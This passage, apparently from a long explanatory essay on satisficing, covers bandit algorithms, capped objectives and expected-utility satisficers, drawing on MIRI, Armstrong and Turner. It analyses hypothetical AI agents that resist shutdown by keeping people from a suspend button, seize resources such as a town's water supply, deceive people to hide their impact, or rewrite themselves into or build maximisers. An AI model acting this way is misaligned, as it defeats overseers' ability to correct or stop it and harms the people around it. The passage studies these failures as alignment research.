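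Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, defined a version for satisficers. Given a level S, a choice adds S minus the chosen option's average reward if that option falls short of S, and nothing if it reaches S. Doing better than S earns no credit. They also wrote an algorithm, SAT-UCB, that tries every option once and then follows these steps at each turn:

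1. If the average reward so far of any option is at least S, choose one of those options.
2. Otherwise, compute an optimistic estimate for each option, which is its average plus a margin that shrinks the more often the program has tried it. If any of these estimates is at least S, choose at random among the options that reach it.
3. Otherwise, choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate, as a standard algorithm called UCB1 does.

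If some option's true average is above S, the expected satisficing regret of SAT-UCB stays below a fixed number however long the program runs. UCB1 has no such limit because it keeps rechecking inferior options, though less and less often. In the worst case SAT-UCB has to explore every option, but the amount of exploration it needs doesn't grow with time. Like the rule that Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi studied, SAT-UCB doesn't halt.

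For each option that falls short of S by an amount d, the limit includes

d + 2/d + 7d/m²,

where m is the margin by which the best option exceeds S. Take one option with an average of 0.5 and another with 0.9. With S = 0.7, the limit on total satisficing regret is about 45, which corresponds to 226 choices of the worse option. With S = 0.85, it rises to about 986. Michel and colleagues could not say whether the term with m is unavoidable, so the true cost of a demanding level may be smaller. Still, a level that leaves some room below the best option comes with a much better guarantee.

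This result corrected a claim by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, in *Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, that the regret of any satisficing algorithm must keep growing, if only slowly. According to Michel and colleagues, the earlier proof treated the program as if it had to find every option above the level, when one is enough.

The guarantee also depends on a clear gap between S and the options below it, because the term 2/d becomes very large when d is tiny. *Satisficing Exploration in Bandit Optimization* (2024) points out that there may be no such gap when the options form a continuous range, such as the settings of a dial. Some settings will then fall short of S by arbitrarily small amounts, which makes bounds of this kind uninformative.

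### When no option reaches the level

If S is higher than every option's average, satisficing regret grows at every step whatever the program does. SAT-UCB then searches for the best option, and its ordinary regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as it does for UCB1. Michel and colleagues tested this with S set to 1 and 20 options whose averages ran from 0 to 0.95. SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1, mainly because of its random exploration early on. The variant SAT-UCB+, which omits the random step, did much better at first and later performed about the same. It did best when S was only just out of reach. However, nobody has proved a constant limit on its satisficing regret.

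SAT-UCB therefore satisfices only if at least one option can meet its threshold. If the designer sets the threshold too high, the program tries to maximise instead. That is harmless when it has only 20 options to choose from, but it defeats the purpose of a threshold meant to prevent maximising.

The rule that Shinriki and colleagues studied, which weights each option's shortfall by its share of past trials, keeps exploring instead. The program moves towards a split of trials that makes the weighted shortfalls equal. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6 and a level of 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, so the better option ends up with two-thirds of the trials and the worse one with a third. The worse option keeps getting that third, so the program's ordinary regret grows linearly.

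The same rule guarantees finite total regret when the level lies between the best option and the second best. Before dividing by the total number of trials, each trial of the best option then raises its score on average, while trials of any other option lower that option's score. But to put the level there, a designer has to know roughly how good the two best options are, which is much of what the program was supposed to find out.

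Shinriki and colleagues therefore tested a way to lower the level based on evidence. The adjusted level sits slightly above the best average seen so far and moves closer to it as evidence builds up that the other options are worse. Suppose the original level is 1.0 and two options have averages of 0.6 and 0.4. The formula gives a level of 0.76 after ten trials of the weaker option and 0.604 after 50. This method avoids the problem of standards that rise with success, because the program recalculates the adjusted level from the original each time and never sets it higher than the original.

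In 1,000 simulated problems with eight options and a starting level of 1.0, the program that adjusted its level had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. Shinriki and colleagues have not proved that their adjustment is the best possible, and they tested it only with rewards of 0 or 1 and constant averages. They also scored every program against the best option, so a program that settled for a satisfactory one scored worse. Their results therefore show how well the adjustment helps a program find the best option, which isn't quite the same as how well it satisfices.

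### Options that only look good enough

Measurement error causes trouble for any rule that takes the first option to pass. Suppose every candidate has a true quality of 0.7, the threshold is 0.9 and the program measures each candidate once, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A candidate passes if its error is at least two standard deviations in the right direction, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes is

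1 − 0.977<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90.

The program will probably accept a candidate, with a measured quality of about 0.94 on average, though none it looked at was actually better than 0.7. With only ten candidates, the chance of a false acceptance would have been about 21 per cent. The problem gets worse if the program is more persistent or needs less compute per candidate, because it then tries more of them. If no candidate can reach the required level, a program with noise-free measurements searches forever, while one with noisy measurements eventually accepts a candidate that falls short. The same false acceptance can happen when a program samples answers from a language model until one passes a test.

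Having a few good candidates helps only a little. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a true quality of 0.95 and the rest are at 0.7. A good candidate passes 69 per cent of the time, but ordinary ones are so much more common that only about 23 per cent of accepted candidates are good.

A simple remedy is to measure each passing candidate again and accept it only if it passes both times. An ordinary candidate then gets through about once in 2,000 tries, and the share of accepted candidates that are good rises to about 90 per cent. This adds few measurements, because few candidates pass the first time. The program has to judge the second measurement separately from the first, which is high partly because the program selected for it. Raising the threshold to 1.0 instead would cut the chance of accepting at least one of 100 ordinary candidates from 90 per cent to about 13 per cent, but it would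 also reject most good candidates.

A bandit algorithm gets a new measurement of an option each time it chooses it. If SAT-UCB settles on a poor option after some lucky rewards, it keeps choosing that option, and the new rewards pull the average back below the level. Michel and colleagues showed that such mistakes lead the algorithm to choose an option short of the level by d at most 2/d² times on average, which is 50 when d is 0.2. A program that halts at the first success collects no further measurements that could reveal a mistake. The method of Reverdy and colleagues has a setting that requires more evidence in advance, so the program is satisfied only when it is sufficiently confident that an option meets the level.

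All these remedies assume that the errors differ from one measurement to the next. If a scoring program overrates long reports, scoring the same long report again will produce another inflated score, which will seem to confirm the first.

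## Capping the score of an agent that maximises

A designer who wants an agent to settle for a finished job can cap the score in its objective. The agent scores 1 if it gets the job done and 0 if it doesn't, so it earns nothing extra for doing the job twice or doing it beautifully. Version (b) of the vessel program has an objective like this. The cap doesn't limit the agent's effort if the agent picks the plan with the highest expected score, even though the goal looks very safe.

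### A cauldron, ten paperclips and a pink car

The cauldron example comes from a talk that Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave at Google. In the published version, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017), he borrows a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey programmed the broom. A full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one 0. The broom searches its possible actions, predicts the score of each, and takes one of the best it can find in the time available.

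Soares argued that the flood is fairly realistic, because a broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can still use any spare resources to become slightly surer. Another bucket would help if the cauldron had a leak or if "full" meant a little above the brim. The broom overfills the cauldron because it maximises the expected value of Mickey's objective, even though that objective is bounded and simple and doesn't reward overfilling the way a point for every bucket would.

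The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, summarises the example with ten paperclips instead. Once the AI has apparently made ten, it always does better by becoming more certain of the count than by doing nothing. It might have miscounted, or its memory might be faulty, so it has a reason to build better instruments and count again. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, at people's expense.

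*Mild optimization*, an article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky for the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that scores 1 if at least one car has been painted pink. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars made it slightly more likely that at least one car was pink, the AI would rank that plan highest.

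The broom pours more water, Bostrom's AI counts again and Yudkowsky's AI makes spares, all for the same reason. Each can score at most 1, but it compares plans by their expected score. When the score is either 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of success, which can keep rising towards 1 without reaching it. Yudkowsky stated the general condition in terms of energy. If for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more erg (a very small unit of energy), the agent will use up all the energy it can reach.

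This condition is hard to meet because the agent must never be completely certain, some further effort must always help, and the agent must gain more from that effort than it loses by making it. If any of these requirements fails, the agent can reach a point where stopping is the best plan.

Maximising can also interfere with attempts to switch an agent off. In an earlier talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky pointed out that even without a survival instinct, the broom has a reason to make more brooms, because they would keep the cauldron full if something happened to the original. He then considered adding a suspend button that, once pressed, changes the scoring so that the broom gets 1 for being suspended and 0 otherwise. Suppose the broom has a 0.999 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.9999 chance of suspending itself properly. Its expected score is then higher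 with the button pressed, so it may press the button itself or provoke somebody into doing so. If suspending itself is harder than filling the cauldron, the broom has a reason to keep people away from the button.

Yudkowsky and Soares both described a correction that gives the agent the same utility whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, but the agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press it. For example, it would approve a software update that disconnected the button. Both presented the problem as unsolved at the time.

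### Why a threshold makes the agent overshoot

Many goals have results measured in amounts, such as litres or dollars, so the designer has to choose what level counts as success. Let the objective be 1 if the result x is above a threshold x<sub>0</sub>, and 0 otherwise. As in version (b), the expected score is then the probability of success, which here is 1 − F(x<sub>0</sub>), where F(x<sub>0</sub>) is the probability that the result is x<sub>0</sub> or less. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) use this formula for an exact threshold, identify x<sub>0</sub> with Simon's aspiration level, and present their work as a formal version of satisficing. But an agent that ranks plans by this formula doesn't settle for a plan that will probably succeed, because it still prefers a 0.98 chance of success to a 0.97 chance.

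Such an agent will also tend to aim well above its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 litres and the agent's current plan delivers an average of 90, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is two standard deviations below the average, so the plan succeeds with a probability of about 0.977. Raising the average to 95 litres increases this to 0.9987. Keeping the average at 90 and halving the standard deviation increases it to 0.99997. The agent gets nothing for the extra litres, but it has a reason to build a large margin or to control more tightly whatever could go wrong.

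### What a price on effort changes

People eventually stop checking a cauldron because they have other things to do. A designer can imitate this by subtracting a small amount from the agent's score for each effort it makes, such as carrying a bucket, taking a measurement or using a second broom.

If an agent is 99.9 per cent certain of success and each further effort halves its doubt, the nth effort raises the probability of success by 0.001/2<sup>n</sup>. This gain never reaches zero, so an agent that maximises only the probability of success never stops. If the agent's score is instead that probability minus 0.0001 for each effort, it stops after three, because the third effort adds 0.000125 to the probability and the fourth would add only 0.0000625. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it stops after 13.

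These numbers depend heavily on how quickly the doubt shrinks. Suppose instead that the doubt left after n efforts is 0.001/(n + 1), so that it takes one effort to halve it, two more to halve it again and another four after that:

| Cost of each effort | Efforts if each one halves the doubt | Efforts if the doubt shrinks more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.0000001 | 13 | 99 |
| 0.0000000001 | 23 | 3,161 |
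| nothing | no end | no end |

When each effort halves the doubt, a thousandfold fall in cost adds only ten efforts, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000. When the doubt shrinks more slowly, the later thousandfold fall in the table multiplies the number of efforts by more than 30. The leaks and sensors in the workshop determine which case applies, and the designer may not know which one it is.

Penalising effort gives the agent a reason to stop, but the designer must also assign a value to everything else that matters. In his talk for MIRI, Soares listed some of what Mickey's objective had left out: −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and even +0.2 if the result is funny. If the designer penalises the broom for using electricity but not for causing water damage, it will choose the plan that floods the floor whenever that saves a little electricity. Soares quoted the computer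 scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

The other weakness is that tasks take less effort as an agent becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people who become smarter and better equipped get more done with the same effort, and that people who seem to have no large ambitions will often agree to wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offers to do it for them. An agent that stops after three efforts in a test may therefore go on for longer once it has better tools, just as a searcher continues for longer when each draw takes less effort. *Can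 we just make it lazy?*, from the same collection, raises the danger that the agent might also avoid effort by building another agent that works harder.

### Preferences that never run out

So far the agent has had a single goal, with a score that somebody wrote down. An advanced AI might instead have a jumble of goals from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably not" to the title question of *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, also from the online resources for their book.

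Yudkowsky and Soares first distinguish satiable from insatiable preferences. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Most people's wish for money, or for a better world, is much harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the sum of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable, because someone with both will still want more after getting enough oxygen.

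An insatiable preference can matter even when it is very weak. Suppose an agent scores 100 for a full cauldron and 0.001 for each pebble it polishes. While the cauldron is empty, the agent ignores the pebbles. Once the cauldron is practically full, polishing is almost the only way left to raise the score, so the agent puts all its spare resources into it. Lowering the score per pebble from 0.001 to 0.000001 doesn't change this behaviour unless polishing also reduces the score in some other way.

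Yudkowsky and Soares add two other ways for an AI to remain unsatisfied. It may have a goal that it is never certain it has achieved, which is the probability argument again. Or it may want to protect something until the end of time, in which case it could use any amount of matter and energy, if only to defend against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Their example is an AI that cares only about painting one car red. It can use extra energy to make sure that the car is red, and more to make sure that nobody ever paints it blue.

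They think that messier goals make the problem worse, because one unsatisfied goal is enough to cause it. If an AI had 50 preferences and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one being insatiable would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. A real system's preferences would come from the same training, so they may well not be independent, and nobody has a good estimate of the real chance for each one.

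However, adding an insatiable preference to a satiable one gives an insatiable total only if nothing else in the total falls as the agent does more. If the agent above also lost 0.002 for the materials used on each pebble, it would never polish any. Many people would like more money but still go home at five o'clock because they also value their evenings. So an AI with an insatiable preference could stop if it had another preference that counted against further activity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this when they write that a powerful AI would give up a little, but not nothing, by leaving people alone, and that it would need a reason to do so. They compare this to the situation of chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want land and wood, although hardly anybody hates them.

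Even a satiable AI could be dangerous, in their view. It might be satisfied only with a whole solar system, or see people as a threat because they could build a rival. Its work would also begin on Earth, and the easiest way to get what it wanted might leave the planet uninhabitable. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers consider satisfying an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources, to avoid needlessly making the AI an adversary.

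### Replies that limit the effort

A real agent needs time and energy to compute its plans. Including a penalty for these in its objective gives the agent a reason to stop planning, just as the penalty for each draw gave a searcher a threshold of 0.8 earlier. It may even give the agent a reason to switch itself off, because if the objective penalises every second of computation, any further thought lowers the score once the doubt is small enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* adds that nobody would pay the electricity bill of an AI that never finished optimising. That is true of an AI that depends on its owner for power, but the worry is about one that can get its own. A penalty on the agent's own computation also leaves it free to run its calculations on somebody else's machine, unless the designer finds a way to penalise that too.

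A time limit in the objective is a stronger measure. The broom's objective has no time limit, so a leak next year matters as much as a leak today. If the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, nothing that happens after noon can affect it, and the agent has no reason to prepare for aliens. A fast, powerful agent can still do a great deal of harm before noon. It also has no reason to clean up afterwards or to stop any other brooms it has set to pouring water.

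Discounting, which gives later results less weight, has a weaker effect. Suppose the agent scores for each day that the cauldron is full, and each day counts 10 per cent less than the one before. A day 100 days from now has a weight of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003. Even a modest penalty for acting outweighs that, but without one the agent will still protect the cauldron on that day, because doing so slightly raises its score.

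The reading-group guide also suggests making the agent risk-averse. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average, so it might turn down an ambitious scheme that could fail. The usual way to model this is to make the score rise more and more slowly as the result improves. But that makes no difference to an agent with only two possible scores, one for success and one for failure, because it ranks its plans by their probability of success whatever those scores are. A risk-averse agent also has a reason to spend resources on making its result more certain, as people do when they buy insurance.

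The cap makes an agent cautious about some gambles. Suppose the broom has a 0.999 chance of success, and could raise this to 0.9999 by taking over the town's water supply. If people catch it, they will empty the cauldron for good. The takeover is worth trying only if the chance of getting caught is below about 0.09 per cent, because the broom would be risking an almost certain success for a tiny improvement. An agent that scored a point for each bucket, with no cap, might accept an even chance of failure to get control of a lake. This caution is an advantage of capped objectives, but it shrinks as the agent gets better at not being caught.

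A designer could also have the agent ignore tiny differences in probability. If it rounds probabilities to four decimal places, then in the example where each effort halves the doubt, the probability of success rounds to 1.0000 after five efforts, and further efforts gain nothing. Ordinary software already does something like this when it stores probabilities in the standard 64-bit format, which can't distinguish a number from 1 if the difference is small enough. The agent in the example would reach that point after 45 efforts if it stored the probability of success rather than the doubt.

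Rounding only produces a tie between stopping and continuing. A plan to pour all night also rounds to 1.0000, so the designer needs to add a rule for choosing the tied plan that uses the fewest resources. Rounding also hides small risks of great harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody rounds to zero. So does a risk of 0.00004, but an agent that takes that risk 10,000 times has about a 33 per cent chance of causing at least one accident.

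### Will an advanced AI maximise anything?

All of these calculations assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In his Stanford talk for MIRI, Yudkowsky gave the usual reason to expect this of advanced systems. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will spend a lot of money on taxis going in circles. Mathematicians have shown that an agent whose preferences avoid this and a few other faults behaves as if it maximises the expected value of some score. Yudkowsky inferred that any sufficiently advanced agent will behave that way.

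Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce this kind of circle, and that companies survive anyway. Avoiding every such fault would take effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways. Calculating expected utility in full is also intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, so a real system could at best approximate it.

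Bales's other objection is that any behaviour fits the description "behaves as if it maximises expected utility". Whatever a machine does, anyone can give those actions a positive score and everything else a score of zero, and call the machine a maximiser. A broom that fills the cauldron and halts maximises an objective that rewards filling the cauldron and halting. Predicting what an AI will do therefore requires some knowledge of its goals. He thinks the goals that might cause trouble are those that apply over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy fully, such as scoring a point for every game of chess won.

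Bales thinks the worry has some substance. He finds it plausible that the pressure to make systems competent pushes them towards approximating a maximiser, though not necessarily very closely. That matters for the probability argument, which relies on the agent acting on tiny differences in probability. An agent whose estimates are off by 1 per cent can't reliably tell a 0.9999 chance from a 0.99999 chance, so it might stop early or carry on pouring, depending on the direction of its errors. The argument about an insatiable preference needs much less precision, because an agent can rank more pebbles above fewer without calculating very well.

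Developers may also be unable to give an advanced AI a capped objective. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about laziness, Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how to instil any particular goal reliably with modern training methods. Developers could penalise a system in training for doing more than a task needed, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would only produce "a surface patch", which would not survive as the system became much more capable. They base this prediction on their reading of past research and their view of which ways of planning are simple and stable, and don't report an experiment that tests it.

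### Penalising side effects

A penalty on effort misses any harm that the designer forgot to list. A more general approach penalises every change the agent makes to the world except the one it was asked to make. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or stopping it from going on as usual. The commenter argues that an AI too limited to understand "without disturbing the world" wouldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. That may be right, but the agents in this section act on a score, so somebody still has to define a disturbance precisely enough to score it.

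In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky wrote the score as

1 − Impact if the cauldron is full, and 0 − Impact if it is empty,

where Impact measures how much else has changed. If the measure works, it does discourage excess. Suppose a simple plan succeeds with a probability of 0.999 and has an impact of 0.01, for an expected score of 0.989. Adding a second broom raises the probability to 0.9995 and the impact to 0.02, which lowers the score to 0.9795, so the agent does without it. The scale of the penalty matters too. If filling the cauldron always had an impact above 1, the agent would do better to leave it empty.

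Measuring impact is hard. Yudkowsky first tried counting the things that an action affects. This works while the agent has a crude picture of the world, but fails once it learns about gravity, because every movement then affects everything. He noted that his hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10<sup>−30</sup> metres per second squared. Every action then gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the agent's choice.

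He then tried measuring how far things have moved. The designer picks a "do nothing" action, written ∅, and adds up the differences between the world after action a and the world after ∅:

Impact(a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |x<sub>i</sub>(a) − x<sub>i</sub>(∅)|,

where each x<sub>i</sub> is some feature of the world, such as the position of a particle. A gentle nudge to the moon now counts for almost nothing. But Yudkowsky listed several ways for an agent to score well on this measure while doing something terrible. An agent that cures cancer could reduce its impact by making sure that the patient still dies, which keeps the death statistics where they would have been. If the weather is chaotic, any action at all will eventually change where every molecule of air ends up, so the agent may as well move them wherever it likes. And it has a reason to make everything within its reach look as if it had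 done nothing, which includes deceiving people.

All of these involve an agent that minimises the penalty as hard as it pursues the task. In the broom example, cutting the impact from 0.01 to 0.009 is worth 0.001 to the agent, twice as much as the extra certainty from a second broom. The agent will therefore work to erase its traces, and after removing the large ones it can start on the small ones. Arbital calls this a pressure to search through "weird extremes" for a way to lower the twentieth decimal place of the impact, and such a search is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure.

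Yudkowsky concludes in that article that a side-effect penalty should be combined with a small, achievable goal and with mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal with limited force. The agent would treat a fairly low impact as good enough, just as it would one pink car. A designer can't get mild optimisation by adding another term to the score, because a maximiser will push that term to its limit too. The agent has to choose among its plans in some way other than taking the one with the highest expected score.

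## Accepting any plan above a threshold

Version (c) of the vessel program chooses differently from a maximiser, because it takes any plan that is likely enough to succeed. An agent that works this way is an expected-utility satisficer. Its designer sets a threshold t, and the agent may carry out any plan a for which

EU(a) ≥ t.

If a full vessel scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a threshold of 0.95 admits every plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

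Accepting any plan above a threshold removes the incentive that led the broom to flood the workshop. An agent with a plan that has a 0.97 chance of success has no reason to look for one at 0.98, so it may fill the vessel, check the sensor and stop. The rule permits this kind of mild optimisation, as Arbital acknowledges, but doesn't require it. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car also passes a threshold of 0.95, and it may involve painting every car on Earth.

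The rule works badly if the score has no cap. Suppose an agent scores one point per paperclip and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 9. A plan with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips has an expected score of 10, so it passes, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. If the designer caps the score at 9, the same plan has an expected score of 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> and fails. The examples below therefore mostly use a score of 0 or 1.

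### The tie-break does the choosing

Suppose the agent has to produce one pink car, its threshold is 0.95, and it can think of five plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Agent's own time | Paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coat, no inspection | 0.90 | 1 hour | 1 tin |
| One coat, then an inspection | 0.97 | 2 hours | 1 tin |
| Two coats, then an inspection | 0.99 | 4 hours | 2 tins |
| Take over a paint factory and paint every car in town | 0.9999 | 300 hours | 10,000 tins |
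| Write a program that maximises the chance of a pink car, and leave it running | 0.99999999 | 1 hour | no limit |

Four of the plans pass the threshold, but it doesn't rank them. The agent needs another rule to choose one, and that rule determines nearly everything about how the agent behaves. The *Satisficer* page on the online forum LessWrong, which indexes posts on the subject, lists a 2015 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

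Simon's rule was to take the first acceptable option. If the agent starts with what car painters usually do, it will probably reach a modest plan first. But a well-designed planner saves time by examining promising plans early, and if "promising" means "likely to succeed", the first plan it examines may be the most extreme one it can think of. The agent then acts like a maximiser, even though it would have accepted a much more modest plan.

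Choosing the acceptable plan that scores lowest on some measure is safer if the designer picks the right measure. An agent that minimises tins of paint will choose one coat and an inspection, while one that minimises hours of its own time will write the program. This tie-break also brings optimisation back, because the agent now minimises the measure as hard as it can, with the threshold as a constraint. It gives no weight to any harm that the designer left out of the measure, so an agent that minimises only spending would steal paint rather than buy it.

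The agent could instead choose at random among the plans that pass. With the table above, it has a 50 per cent chance of picking one of the two extreme plans. Suppose there are 97 paint factories within reach and the agent lists the takeover of each as a separate plan. That makes 100 acceptable plans, of which 98 are extreme, so the chance of picking an extreme plan rises to 98 per cent. A designer who relies on random choice needs a good reason to think that most of the listed plans are harmless.

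The same problem comes up inside each plan, because an agent can satisfice over whole plans and still optimise hard in the details. An agent that has settled on one coat and an inspection still has to choose a brush, a supplier and a way to inspect the car. Arbital points out that at many of these steps, a program can take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one.

### Armstrong's argument

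The best-known objection to satisficers comes from a short post that Armstrong published in October 2011. He considered an agent that can rewrite its own code, and compared two situations. In one there is an agent that maximises the score U, and in the other there is an agent that satisfices it. In general,

E(U, given a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U),

where E stands for the average. Whenever the two agents would decide differently, the maximiser's decision has the higher expected score. Armstrong allowed an exception for a world in which others punish an agent just for being a maximiser.

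If the satisficer could reach its threshold by some complicated strategy, then by the inequality it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to find the strategy. When the strategy takes a lot of planning and the rewrite takes a few lines of code, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find an exceptionally good way to ban such rewrites, people should assume that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers.

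The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to, despite the title of Armstrong's post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A commenter asked why an agent already above its threshold would bother. Armstrong replied that the agent might not meet the threshold if it stayed as it was, but would if it became a maximiser. That is a good reply for an agent that hasn't yet found an acceptable plan. An agent that already has a plan at 0.97 gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, and whether it does so depends on how it breaks ties between acceptable plans.

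Another commenter doubted that any rewriting was necessary, since a satisficer can act like a maximiser without changing its code if that is the best way to reach the threshold. A third commenter replied with an example set on a game show. Sally accepts anything with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected result will be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, exactly her threshold.

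Breaking ties at random would still leave her with a reason for the rewrite, because if she were equally likely to take the 9 or the 10, her expected result would be 8.75. She could avoid the rewrite by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Refusing the first offer is the only strategy that reaches 9, so she would adopt it and remain a satisficer. A maximiser would do the same in this case, but when several strategies meet the threshold, her behaviour can differ from a maximiser's.

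Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "satisficer". One commenter described a choice between 20 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number and a 10 per cent chance of none. A maximiser of paperclips takes the gamble, and the commenter thought a satisficer would choose the certain 20. Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent, since both options have an expected value above its threshold of 9. If the score is capped at 9, the gamble is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is below the threshold. So an agent with a capped score has a reason not to hand over to a maximiser with an uncapped one, but that reason doesn't apply to a maximiser with the same capped score.

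A natural fix is to require the agent to keep its expected score above the threshold in future too. Armstrong had tried something like this and couldn't make it work. Once the agent's estimate reached the threshold, the agent could keep it there by blinding itself or switching itself off, because an estimate never falls without new information.

Commenters also pointed out that a satisficer doesn't have to change itself. It can build a maximiser as a helper, as in the last plan in the table, and the helper may keep working long after the satisficer's threshold is met. A ban on self-modification wouldn't prevent this.

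### Consistent but not stable

Arbital describes the weakness by calling satisficers reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and so would be willing to build another agent that decides the same way. It is reflectively stable if it would not change how it decides or build a successor that decides differently. Arbital's reason is that a satisficer is willing to build another satisficer but may be equally willing to build a maximiser.

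Sally's game shows that a satisficer can be inconsistent. Her way of deciding gives her only 8.5, so she can't approve of it if her threshold is 9. If her threshold is 8.4, both ways of deciding pass, and she is consistent but not stable, as Arbital says. Arbital's description therefore fits only satisficers whose own methods meet their thresholds.

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, and the change will hardly ever be reversed, because turning back would usually lower the maximiser's expected score. A satisficer that is mild on a typical day can therefore be unlikely to stay mild for years. Suppose it chooses at random among its acceptable plans, and one in 100 of them involves creating a maximiser. The chance that it avoids all such plans over 100 separate decisions is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If only one plan in 1,000 involves creating a maximiser, the chance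 of avoiding them all over 1,000 decisions is also about 37 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the agent can create a maximiser. Arbital makes an exception for a system that does all its thinking with fixed, known algorithms and sets up nothing in its environment more complicated than a pocket calculator. The ordinary software described earlier mostly meets that condition, but an agent that writes and runs programs as part of its job doesn't.

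### Most goals, most of the time

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, argued in November 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power even if they never become maximisers or build them. He and his colleagues had already shown that in many simple environments, the best policy for most goals is to stay alive and keep options open. His new argument didn't require the agent to look for the best policy.

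Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a general version, in which a satisficer picks at random, with equal chances, from the "outcome lotteries" whose expected utility is at least t. An outcome lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and in a predictable world it is a single outcome.

Their key idea is retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They use the video game Pac-Man as an example, with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Any utility function that sends him to the ghost can be turned into two others that keep him alive, one by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's and the other by swapping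 it with the apple's.

For the theorem, let A be a small set of options and B a larger one that contains n copies of A. A copy means that someone can swap the labels of some outcomes, turn A into part of B, and leave the full list of available options unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the agent's chances of choosing each option depend only on the options' expected utilities. Then, for every utility function u,

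(number of reorderings of u that make B likelier than A) ≥ n × (number that make A likelier than B).

A reordering of u assigns the same utilities to different outcomes, and each reordering represents a possible goal. In the theorem, "most" means most of these reorderings, counted equally regardless of how likely developers are to give an AI each goal.

"Power" also has a special meaning here. Staying alive counts as seeking power because a living Pac-Man can still reach many different endings. An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone losing anything. For example, Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic mapmaker whose owners would want it to keep itself running.

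The result covers maximisers, satisficers, agents that try to get the worst outcome, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. It also covers quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a distribution, if that distribution gives every option the same chance. Even an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three. This depends on the agent steering towards the ending it picked, since a Pac-Man that pressed buttons at random would soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

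### One shutdown and two other outcomes

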